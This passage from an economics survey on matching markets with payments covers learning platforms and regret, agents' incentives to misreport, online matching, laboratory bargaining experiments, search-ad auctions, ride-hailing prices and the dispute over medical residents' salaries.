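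Cen and Shah study how each agent fares when the agents themselves do the learning. In each round, every agent reports optimistic estimates of his or her value for each partner, and the platform runs deferred acceptance on the reports. An agent's regret is the total difference between what the best stable partner would have provided and what the agent gets.

Without payments, somebody's regret can grow in proportion to time, even after everyone has learned their own preferences. In Roth's example, Rosa's favourite, Quentin, is worth 3 to her and Paul is worth 1. If the men propose, the rule gives her Paul in every round, so her regret is 2,000 after 1,000 rounds. If the women propose, Paul's regret grows by 3 in every round instead. Lydia Liu, Horia Mania and Michael Jordan found this conflict in 2020. They could guarantee that regret would grow slowly only when they measured it against an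 agent's worst stable partner.

If partners split their surplus equally, only one matching is stable, so each agent's best and worst stable partners are the same. Cen and Shah prove that every agent's regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies Rosa's regret without payments by 1,000. Their upper bound on regret also rises steeply with the number of agents and becomes very large if an agent's share would be almost the same with two different partners.

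Having only one stable matching does not guarantee that agents can learn. Payments could distort the reports used to compute the matching and keep the market from settling on the right one, so Cen and Shah have to prove separately that agents can still learn under equal splitting.

Agents can also have low regret in this sense and still want to leave, because Cen and Shah use the weaker notion of stability. In the earlier market with surpluses of 10, 9, 9 and 1, the equal split creates a surplus of 11 out of a possible 18. Each agent's regret almost stops growing, but the Subset Instability is 18 − 11 = 7 in every round.

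### When agents can lie to a platform that learns

Both results depend on agents being honest. Jagadeesan and colleagues set aside the possibility that agents manipulate their feedback, and Cen and Shah assume that agents report their actual estimates.

Agents have a considerable incentive to misreport, because a successful lie benefits them in every round. Understating Carl's value saved Ann 0.75 under the equal split, which comes to 750 over 1,000 rounds. Her gain grows in proportion to time, while the regret from learning grows only logarithmically. She could lie by giving Carl worse ratings than he deserves, without ever stating a false value.

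VCG payments are the obvious remedy, but they are harder to learn than a matching. Ann's payment depends on the value Bob and Carl could create without her, and a platform that has found the best matching stops pairing Bob with Carl. It therefore has to use some rounds on an inferior matching to learn what Ann owes. Ann also gains some influence over her own payment, because her early reports affect which pairs the platform tries and therefore what it knows about Bob.

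*VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2020) defines regret as the shortfall from the VCG outcome in total surplus and in the payoffs of the seller and the agents. Even if everyone is honest, regret must grow at least as fast as *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of rounds. After a million rounds, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000, while √*T* is 1,000. The paper's algorithm, VCG-Learn, achieves the *T*^(2/3) rate up to logarithmic and problem-specific factors. It is truthful and voluntary only asymptotically, so in the short run an agent may still gain by lying or lose by taking part.

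A more recent algorithm allows market conditions to change. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, study a seller who runs one auction after another while bidders' values shift with the state of the market. Because the market never resets, a dishonest bidder can do lasting harm by steering it into a bad state. The seller keeps each allocation policy in place for a long period before updating it, so that the market can settle and the data are reliable. Each policy also includes some random experimentation. With high probability, the mechanism becomes approximately efficient, truthful and voluntary in the long run. The theorem concerns auctions with one seller, so it does not address sellers who lie or pairs who leave.

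For markets without payments between partners, *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* (2024) gives a learning algorithm that ends with deferred acceptance. It is truthful for the agents who learn, and they have low regret against their best stable match. These guarantees cover one side of the market, and by Roth's theorem, no stable rule can be truthful for everyone.

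Another way to avoid false reports is to stop asking traders for their values. If the platform names a price and each trader accepts or refuses, a trader who cares only about the current round has no reason to answer falsely. *No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a market where a new buyer and a new seller arrive in each of *T* rounds. It measures the platform's regret, which is how far its total gains from trade fall short of those from the best fixed prices in hindsight. If the platform must never lose money in any round, no algorithm can bring its average regret per round to zero. If it only has to break even over the whole period, it can spend earlier profits on experiments. Its total regret then grows at most like √*T* if it sees the traders' values after each round, and like *T*^(3/4) if it sees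 only one yes-or-no answer. Even the best fixed prices can miss a large part of the possible gains.

Later papers extend this approach to larger markets. *Online Two-Sided Markets* (2025) has one seller and several buyers, and also requires the budget to balance only over the whole period. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (2026) has many traders on both sides. The platform posts prices and arranges as many trades as possible among those who accept, without considering that Ann prefers Carl to Dora. Honest answers are best for traders who do not look ahead, but traders who return every week may refuse a good price now to get a better one later.

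None of these papers provides a rule that learns how much agents on both sides value particular partners, keeps outcomes close to stable, and makes honest feedback best for everyone. Such a rule would have a permanent cost, because the VCG subsidy that makes both sides truthful does not shrink towards zero as the platform learns, unlike the subsidy that keeps agents from leaving. In the running example, the platform would still owe 11 in every round after it had learned all the agents' values.

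### Agents who arrive one at a time

A platform may also have to act before it knows who will arrive later. In the online assignment games of Martinez and colleagues, the platform sees an agent's values on arrival but must decide at once whether to make a match and at what price. They turn Subset Instability into a stability index, defined as 1 minus the ratio of instability to the highest possible surplus, so a stable outcome scores 1.

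If the platform could wait to set prices, the index could be as high as the share of the possible surplus that the matching achieves. If it has to set prices immediately, an equal split guarantees at least half of that. Suppose Alice and Dori can create a surplus of 1, and the platform matches them. A new partner may later appear who could also create a surplus of 1 with one of them. If the platform gave Alice 0.7 and Dori 0.3, and the new partner suits Dori, those two could gain 0.7 by trading with each other. With 0.5 each, the instability is 0.5 whichever of them the new partner suits. If the platform always makes the first match, no other way of setting the price has a better worst case.

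The guarantees depend on what the platform knows and can undo. The table covers markets where the sellers are present from the start and the buyers arrive one by one:

| Market | Share of possible surplus | Stability index |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus depends only on the seller, worst case | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Surplus depends only on the seller, average with random prices | 63% | 63% |
| Surplus depends on both partners, and sellers can be reassigned, worst case | 1/2 | At least 1/4 |
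| Surplus depends on both partners, and matches are final | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Ann and Bob value Carl differently, so their market belongs in one of the last two rows. If matches are final and the first buyer creates a surplus of 1, the next buyer might create a surplus of 1,000 or might never arrive, and no rule does well in both cases.

An algorithm sets the random prices in the second row before any buyer arrives. If each buyer then gets the best remaining offer, a buyer cannot gain by lying about which sellers are suitable, but might gain by arriving earlier.

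Users benefit from arriving late when the platform learns from the first arrivals. Chakraborty and Gupta (2026), in *Arrival-Time Incentive Compatibility in Random Order Online Bipartite Matching*, point out that a leading algorithm uses roughly the first 37% of users only to gather information and does not serve them. The algorithm guarantees 37% of the best total on average if users arrive in random order, but users who understand it will delay, so the order will no longer be random.

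Their remedy is to give every place in the queue the same chance of service. When there are as many users as servers, everyone gets a server, so the chances are equal. The platform matches the first users at random. It then assigns each later user the server they would get in the best matching of the arrivals so far, if that server is still free. In a large market, this guarantees about 16% of the best total. The guarantee falls towards 2% as users come to outnumber servers. If some users cannot be matched with some servers, no rule with equal chances can guarantee more than 1/*n* of the best total, where *n* is the number of users.

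Chakraborty and Gupta assume that users care only about being served, not by whom, and that they choose when to arrive without knowing how the platform will rate them. Their approach does not use payments, although paying users who arrive early would also remove the reason to wait.

Platforms can also let people queue, which gives them time to find a compatible partner. Yang and Varma (2025), in *Near-Optimal Regret-Queue Length Tradeoff in Online Learning for Two-Sided Markets*, study a platform that does not know how many customers and servers will join at each price. Trying out prices helps it learn but can make queues longer. Their pricing policy comes close to the best possible trade-off between lost profit and average queue length within a class of policies. The platform maximises its own profit, not its users' surplus.

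## What happens when real people and platforms use such payments?

The theorems assume that agents know what they want and never overlook a profitable deal. This is hard to check in most markets, because an outsider cannot see how much a client values a decorator. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign each participant a value for every partner and pay cash based on the outcome, so they know which matching is best and which payments are stable.

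### Bidding for a place

The earliest of these experiments compared rules with and without money. In *An Experimental Examination into the Design of Decentralized Methods*, Olson and Porter (1994) had participants compete for positions, with at most one position each. Two of the rules were auctions, one ascending and one sealed-bid, based on Vickrey's. The other two used no real money. Participants chose positions in turn under one and used an artificial currency under the other.

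Both auctions led to efficient assignments, and the rules without money did significantly worse. One reason is that rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one position to another, as they did with Ann and Bob. But the auctions' efficiency came at the expense of the participants' surplus. If ten people each value a single position at about 10, an auction gives it to the person who values it most but takes almost all of the 10 in payment. A free lottery may give it to someone else, but the group keeps nearly the full value. The auction is better for participants only if they get some of the money back.

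Bidders also don't always report truthfully when it is in their interest. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that prices in sealed second-price auctions for one good averaged about 11% above what honest bids would have produced. In ascending auctions, prices soon settled near the honest level. Sealed bidders may have thought that bidding higher was free, since the winner does not pay their own bid. In an ascending auction, bidders only had to decide whether to stay in at the current price. This is a practical reason to prefer the ascending auction of Demange, Gale and Sotomayor to sealed VCG reports, although both lead to the same payments if everyone is honest.

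### Bargaining without a platform

Other experiments let participants find partners and agree on payments themselves. In *Matching and Efficiency in the Baseball Free-Agent System*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1995) modelled the market for professional baseball players whose contracts have run out. They tested the existing system, a variant that the teams had introduced informally and arbitrators had ruled illegal, and their own new matching mechanism. They judged the new mechanism to have several desirable properties.

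In one experiment, three "managers" and three "players" negotiated salaries by telephone without full information about what each match was worth, and agreements were final. He, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Decentralized Matching with Transfers* that 14 of the 150 possible matches (9.3%) never formed. In a stable outcome, everyone would have been matched.

Agranov, Dianat and colleagues (2026), in *Paying to Match*, made agreements provisional. Their 192 participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, traded in markets with three people on each side: one low, one medium and one high type. Anyone could propose a split to anyone on the other side, and a match lasted until one partner accepted or made a better deal elsewhere. The market closed after 30 seconds without activity. Half of the sessions used the first list of surpluses below, and the other half used the second:

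| Pair | Like-with-like market | Opposites market |
|---|---|---|
| Low and low | 8 | 8 |
| Low and medium | 16 | 32 |
| Low and high | 24 | 56 |
| Medium and medium | 32 | 48 |
| Medium and high | 48 | 64 |
| High and high | 72 | 72 |

In the first market, the best matching pairs participants of the same type and creates a total surplus of 112. In the second, it pairs each high type with a low type and the two medium types with each other, for a total of 160. In half of the sessions for each market, everyone saw all the surpluses. In the other half, participants knew the surpluses they could create with the three possible partners but not which partner would create which surplus, and they learned this only by matching.

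| | Like with like, full information | Opposites, full information | Like with like, partial information | Opposites, partial information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matching formed | 94% | 73% | 84% | 39% |
| Outcome stable | 78% | 14% | 54% | 3% |
| Best matching, and no pair could gain more than 5 | 93% | 58% | 78% | 19% |
| Matches split roughly equally | 79% | 32% | 67% | 39% |

People were much better at finding the right partner than at finding stable payments. With full information, 59% of the opposites markets reached the best matching but with payments that some pair could have improved on. The gains these pairs missed were often small, and the average total surplus was 157.5 out of 160.

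Equal splits explain much of the difference between the two markets. In the first, an equal split of the best matching gives the three types 4, 16 and 36, and is stable. In the second, it gives each high type 28, which is unstable because the two high types could create 72 together. Each high type could also create 64 with the medium type on the other side, so stability requires that pair to get at least 64 between them. Adding this condition for both high types gives a total of at least 128 for the four people. The two medium types have only 48 between them, so the high types must get at least 80 together, or 40 each on average.

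With full information, high types averaged 38.87 across all the opposites markets. The participants had moved from an equal split to slightly short of a stable one. With partial information, high types averaged 36.33.

Lack of information cannot be the whole reason for this, because by the end of about nine in ten of the markets with partial information, everyone on at least one side had worked out what they could create with each partner. Agranov and colleagues suggest that participants aimed for a payoff that seemed good enough for their type and searched much less once they had it. Personal bargaining style had little effect on what people earned, and their type mattered far more.

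He and colleagues tested the role of equal splits more directly, with 296 participants at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. They designed four markets with three people on each side, all of which could create at most 200. An equal split was stable in two of them:

| Who belongs with whom | Equal split stable? | Best matching formed | Outcome stable | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
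| Best with best | Yes | 83% | 76% | 96% |
| No simple pattern | Yes | 74% | 54% | 93% |
| Best with worst | No | 43% | 7% | 87% |
| No simple pattern | No | 26% | 5% | 84% |

Shapley and Shubik's theory predicts that all four markets will reach the best matching every time. These figures come from a first round of experiments in which trading usually stopped after three minutes, so some people had no time to replace a partner who left. In a repeat of the experiment without the time limit, the differences between markets shrank but did not disappear.

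They also added a fourth person to one side, identical to the person in the weakest position on that side. As with the extra Bob, competition should then leave both with nothing in any stable outcome. In the experiment, fewer than 1% of these competitors' payoffs were zero, and in the first round of experiments their payoffs were often about the same as without the extra person. He and colleagues explain this with a bargaining model in which competitors do not undercut each other because they expect that doing so would start a price war.

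This is a warning against using the core to predict what people will negotiate on their own. It matters less for a platform that calculates prices from reports, because it can impose the competitive price. Agranov and colleagues suggest that a central clearinghouse may be most useful in markets like the opposites market, where people rarely find stable payments themselves. Neither their experiment nor that of He and colleagues included a clearinghouse, so we do not know whether participants would have reported honestly to one.

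### Advertising auctions

Online advertising is the largest market where companies have used VCG payments. When someone searches the web, the search engine sells several positions on the results page, and higher positions get more clicks. If an advertiser values each click at a fixed amount, a position is worth that amount times the number of clicks it gets. The advertisers are the buyers in an assignment game, and the search engine owns all the goods. Because only the buyers need a reason to be truthful, the search engine can charge the lowest equilibrium prices and keep the money, without the subsidy that made truthfulness expensive for Ann and Carl.

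Google nevertheless chose another rule for its search advertisements in 2002. In a generalised second-price auction, each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz compared this rule with VCG in 2007. In their example, three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2 and compete for two positions that get 200 and 100 clicks an hour. If all bids are honest, the payments per hour are:

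| | Generalised second-price | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 200 × $4 = $800 | 100 × $4 + 100 × $2 = $600 |
| Second position | 100 × $2 = $200 | 100 × $2 = $200 |

Under VCG, the first advertiser pays for the harm it causes the other two. The second loses 100 clicks worth $4 each, and the third loses 100 clicks worth $2 each.

The generalised second-price rule looks like Vickrey's auction, but bidding one's true value is not always best. Suppose the second position gets 199 clicks instead of 100. If the first advertiser bids its true value, it gains ($10 − $4) × 200 = $1,200. If it bids $3, it drops to the second position, loses only one click and gains ($10 − $2) × 199 = $1,592.

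With the original numbers, the second advertiser can bid $3 instead of $4 without losing the second position. The first advertiser then pays 200 × $3 = $600, which is the VCG payment. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz proved that there is always an equilibrium with the same positions and payments as under VCG. The other equilibria in which no advertiser would want to swap positions with the one above earn the search engine at least as much. They correspond to the other stable outcomes of the assignment game.

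If advertisers settle on the equilibrium with the lowest prices, a search engine earns no more from the generalized second-price auction than from VCG, but it has little reason to switch. Hal Varian and Christopher Harris of Google wrote in 2014 that the company had considered VCG for search in 2002 but decided against it, partly because it was harder to explain. Advertisers who were used to bidding below their values would also have had to raise their bids, and until they did, Google would have earned less. In 2012 Google switched to VCG for advertisements on other companies' websites. Facebook, which had no established second-price auction to replace, also adopted VCG.

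Display advertising has since moved toward first-price auctions. Google switched its main exchange for publishers to this format in 2019 and did the same for most advertisements it places on other websites in 2021. Winners now pay what they bid, so bidders have to guess how far below their value to bid. One explanation for the change is that the same space was often sold through several auctions in a row, and bidding honestly is no longer the best strategy when a second-price auction is held inside another auction.

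Truthful bidding also depends on advertisers trusting the platform to follow its own rule. In August 2024, a US federal court found that Google had used changes to its search auction to raise prices, and that advertisers had little opportunity to notice. We can learn little from these companies' choices about which rule matches advertisers better, because advertisers' true values are private and the companies differ in much more than their auctions.

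### Prices for rides

Unlike a search engine, a ride-hailing platform does not own what it sells, so drivers can refuse a trip and wait for a better one. In 2019, Hongyao Ma, Fei Fang and David Parkes proposed prices that give drivers no reason to refuse.

Suppose two drivers are downtown at 10:00 and driving costs them nothing. One rider there would pay 60 for a trip to a suburb that will have no more customers that night. A concert across town will end at 10:30, and two riders there would pay 50 and 30. In the best plan, one driver takes the downtown rider and the other drives to the concert for the rider who would pay 50, for a total value of 110.

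If the platform prices each place and moment separately, the price of the downtown trip falls to zero, because there are two drivers for one rider at 10:00. A driver who expects to earn anything at the concert will refuse the trip. If both drivers go to the concert, the total value is only 80, and the rider who would have paid 60 gets no car.

Ma, Fang and Parkes instead work out what one more driver would add at each place and time. Here an extra driver downtown at 10:00 would add 30, by serving the third rider, and so would an extra driver at the concert at 10:30. An extra driver in the suburb would add nothing. The price of a trip is then

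*price = cost of driving + value of an extra driver at the start − value of an extra driver at the destination.*

The trip to the suburb costs 30 − 0 = 30, and so does the ride home from the concert. Both drivers earn 30 over the evening, whichever job they get. Under the formula, a driver earns more for a trip that ends where there are no customers and less for one that ends in a busy place.

Any common price from 30 to 50 would support this plan, and the platform uses the lowest equilibrium prices, which are best for riders. If a driver refuses a trip, the platform recalculates the plan from everyone's current position. Ma, Fang and Parkes proved that always accepting is a subgame perfect equilibrium under these rules, and that the outcome is efficient, balances the budget and lies in the core at every stage. They also proved that no mechanism with these properties can make accepting a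 driver's best choice whatever the other drivers do.

The result extends the theory of stable prices to markets that change over time, but it assumes that the platform knows riders' values and future demand. It also assumes that drivers differ only in when and where they start, which rules out drivers who must be home by midnight or dislike a particular neighbourhood. Ma, Fang and Parkes found in simulations that their prices lead to higher surplus and more equal earnings than prices based only on current conditions. The simulated drivers follow the equilibrium, so a trial would be needed to find out whether real drivers accept more trips.

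### Salaries for medical residents

American hospitals set residents' salaries before the medical match. In 2002 a group of residents sued over this system in *Jung v. AAMC*, arguing that it kept their pay low. Bulow and Levin (2006), in *Matching and Price Competition*, supported part of this argument with a model in which firms set one salary for a position, regardless of who fills it, before workers are matched.

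For example, suppose three hospitals hire one doctor each and the doctors care only about pay. Each step up in a doctor's quality is worth 1 to the first hospital, 2 to the second and 3 to the third. If hospitals can make personal offers, the lowest equilibrium salaries are 0, 1 and 3. The third hospital has to pay the best doctor 3 because otherwise the second hospital would offer that doctor more.

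When the hospitals post salaries in advance, the second hospital has to be more careful. If it posts 3 and the third hospital posts slightly more, it must pay 3 to a less able doctor. It therefore competes less aggressively. No fixed set of salaries is an equilibrium, because someone could always gain by posting a little more or a lot less, so hospitals vary their salaries unpredictably. The average results are:

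| | Weakest doctor | Middle doctor | Best doctor | All doctors | All hospitals' profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal offers, lowest equilibrium salaries | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Salaries posted in advance | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 2.31 | 5.33 |

Total pay falls by 1.69, and the pay gap between the best and weakest doctors shrinks by about half. Profits rise by 1.33, so most of what the doctors lose goes to the hospitals. The other 0.36 is lost because the best doctor does not always go to the third hospital. Bulow and Levin found more generally that wages are lower and more compressed than in any competitive equilibrium, that little efficiency is lost, and that the best firms gain the most.

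The main theoretical objection is that hospitals in the real match can set up several contracts and choose the order in which they try to fill them, as Niederle points out in *Competitive Wages in a Match with Ordered Contracts*. The second hospital could offer a contract at a salary of 3 only to the best doctor, and a lower-paid contract in case that doctor goes elsewhere. It could then compete for the best doctor without the risk of overpaying another one. Niederle shows that the low-wage outcome is no longer an equilibrium when hospitals can do this.

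Some markets for medical fellowships, the specialist training that some doctors take after residency, use a match and others do not. Niederle and Roth compared the two and found no association between a match and low pay. In *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match*, Nikhil Agarwal concludes that the match is probably not the primary cause of low salaries. But he notes that the comparison does not explain why fellowships without a match also pay less than the plaintiffs' competitive benchmark.

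Agarwal's own explanation is that doctors accept lower pay to get good training, and the reduction acts as an implicit tuition fee. In the example, suppose the best doctor considers training at the third hospital worth 2 more than training at the second. The third hospital then has to pay only 1 instead of 3, even if every salary offer is tailored to the individual doctor. Agarwal estimated in 2015 that this effect lowers salaries in family medicine by about $23,000 on average. Competition for doctors cannot remove the effect as long as places at the best programmes are scarce.

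In *The Flexible-Salary Match*, Vincent Crawford, who developed the salary-adjustment process with Alexander Kelso, proposed letting salaries vary within the match. Hospitals and doctors could rank combinations of partner and salary, and a version of deferred acceptance would determine both the matches and the salaries. Under gross substitutes, such a procedure can give doctors no reason to misreport their preferences, but hospitals with several places may still gain by misreporting theirs. The proposal would answer the complaint about posted salaries, but doctors would still pay the implicit tuition.

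The NRMP has not adopted the idea, and the argument has moved to Congress. In 2004 Congress exempted medical matching programmes from antitrust law, which ended the residents' lawsuit. The staff of the House Judiciary Committee now want Congress to consider repealing that exemption. The House Judiciary Committee's *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), an interim staff report based on 1,580 documents and interviews with two doctors, presents several figures on pay:

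- Residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, while physicians earned $374,000.
- Half of all first-year salaries lie within a range of $9,000.
- More than 95% of hospitals pay all their new residents the same, whatever their specialty or qualifications.

These figures fit Bulow and Levin's prediction of impersonal, compressed salaries, but they also fit other explanations. The government pays for much of residency training, and many hospitals might choose uniform pay even without a match. The committee's staff treat the uniformity as strong evidence that hospitals are fixing wages, but they do not compare residencies with a similar market that has no match.

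NRMP (2025) defended the system in an open letter, arguing that federal funding and a fixed number of places determine pay, and that salaries face downward pressure because applicants outnumber places. It also says that the match does not prevent applicants from negotiating, while the committee's staff argue that applicants cannot negotiate in practice because they must accept whatever place they get. NRMP adds that the exemption protects only running or joining a match and does not encourage agreements on pay. The 2025 match filled 99.4% of 43,237 places, but this does not show that the pay is right.

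In April 2025, Representative Victoria Spartz introduced a House bill to repeal the exemption. Senator Mike Lee's office announced a Senate version in April 2026 (*Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act*, 2026). PolicySoup's page tracking the House bill, *Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act*, lists it as still in committee. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Repeal would let residents sue again, but it would not change the matching procedure or require hospitals to negotiate salaries.

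New lawsuits concern applications for medical residency, the stage before the match, rather than residents' salaries. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, describes a physician's antitrust claim against the Association of American Medical Colleges, which runs the main application system. According to the complaint, applying costs an average of about $1,800 per person, because applicants often apply to dozens of programmes. In another case, one supplier of application software is suing a competitor. Roth thinks the match solved the old problem of rushed offers, but electronic applications have created congestion before the match begins.
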